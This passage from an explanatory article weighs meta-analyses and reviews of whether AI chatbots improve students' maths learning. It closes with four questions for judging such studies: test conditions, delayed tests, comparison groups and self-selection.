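The best reply to the critics is Strohmaier and colleagues' meta-analysis of maths learning, which they update every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants. Its average effect is 0.52, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. The average was 0.57 in the previous version, before the researchers removed one study whose control group did not meet their criteria and another that used someone else's data without acknowledgement. They also found weak evidence *against* publication bias, though the interval extends down to zero after correction for it.

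The average effect reported by Strohmaier and colleagues does not show that a chatbot alone teaches maths. The estimated effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented ordinary teaching, 0.21 when neither group had a teacher, and only 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher. They suggest that teachers may help students use AI well, but students with both a teacher and AI may just have received more help than those with a teacher alone. In nine of the studies, AI supported teachers or researchers, so the students did not necessarily use it themselves.

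Seventeen of the 37 studies did not assign students or classes at random. The average for trials that randomised individual students was 0.35, though the researchers could not tell whether the method of assignment affected the results. They analysed 13 characteristics of the studies, but not whether students could use AI during the test, so they did not make the correction that reduced Maier and colleagues' average to about zero.

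Strohmaier and colleagues point out that 0.52 is close to the average of 0.55 in an earlier meta-analysis of digital tools in maths and science. That makes the result look less extraordinary, but the older figure may be inflated too. Downes, an education researcher, argues that poor meta-analyses were common long before AI. He was responding to Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, who writes in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that poor studies have contaminated the field.

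Lawson and colleagues argue that Deng's and Wang's teams should be judged on claims about learning, even though they reported effects on "performance", a term that could include work done with AI. Deng and colleagues ask in their title whether ChatGPT enhances *learning*, and Wang and Fan recommended it to support learning. Deng and colleagues did acknowledge that many of the studies had poorly planned sample sizes, weak checks on whether the groups started out equal, and simple outcome measures.

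The objection about unequal teaching is part of a debate much older than chatbots. In 1983, Richard Clark argued that media do not affect learning by themselves, and that gains credited to a new technology usually come from a change in teaching. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a technology can have features that improve learning when combined with a suitable method. Fast feedback on every draft may be one such feature of chatbots. If so, a class without fast feedback is a realistic comparison for a school deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but testing whether a chatbot gives better feedback than a person requires a comparison class that gets feedback from a person.

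### Reviews that do not calculate an average

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviewed 70 empirical studies to find out which risks researchers report, without combining the results into one number. Computer scientists mostly study the system, including bias, false answers, privacy and whether small changes in a question produce different replies. Researchers in education and psychology study the people who use it, and report risks that include over-reliance, weaker independent learning skills, less brain activity and a loss of students' control over their own learning.

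Delikoura and colleagues explain some of these risks with cognitive load theory, which separates the effort of dealing with how material is presented from the effort that builds understanding. A chatbot's clear summary reduces the first kind of effort, but it may also reduce the second if students no longer have to connect ideas themselves. The review includes a proposed explanation of how flaws in an LLM could lead to poorer learning, but a list of reported risks cannot show how common or large the harm is.

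The Microsoft review, written before the retraction, cited Wang and Fan's large gain alongside studies that found small gains, no effect or harm, and concluded that researchers had not reached a consensus. It advises teachers to make sure students know the basics of a subject before they use AI, to teach them what AI can and cannot do, to use it to supplement ordinary teaching, and to choose tools that keep students engaged. Strohmaier and colleagues' results agree with the advice to supplement teaching but fit less well with the advice to teach the basics first, because their estimated effect was largest in primary schools and below, at 0.83. However, young children may have used AI mainly with adults' help, which is different from giving each child a chatbot.

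The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* distinguishes more clearly between performance and learning. According to the summary in Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, students often produce better work with AI, but the gains frequently disappear and sometimes reverse when they lose access to it. Stanford's AI Hub for Education reached a similar conclusion in its March 2026 review. The review's 20 strong causal studies came from a collection of more than 800 papers, so the number of publications is a poor guide to how much is known.

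### Four questions to ask about a new study

These questions apply both to a single study and to the studies behind an average.

1. Did students take the test without AI? If they could still use it, the result is assisted performance, however the researchers label it.
2. Did the researchers test them again days or weeks later? Only three of the 37 maths studies in Strohmaier and colleagues' meta-analysis included a delayed test. The average effect on those tests was 0.72, which gives no sign that gains fade, but three studies are too few to rely on.
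3. What did the comparison group do during the same time? The Nigerian programme's control group had no extra lessons, while the Harvard tutor had to compete with a well-taught class.
4. Who chose to use AI? If students chose for themselves, as in PISA, selection may explain the result. The same caution applies within a randomised trial to any comparison between students who asked for explanations and students who asked for answers.
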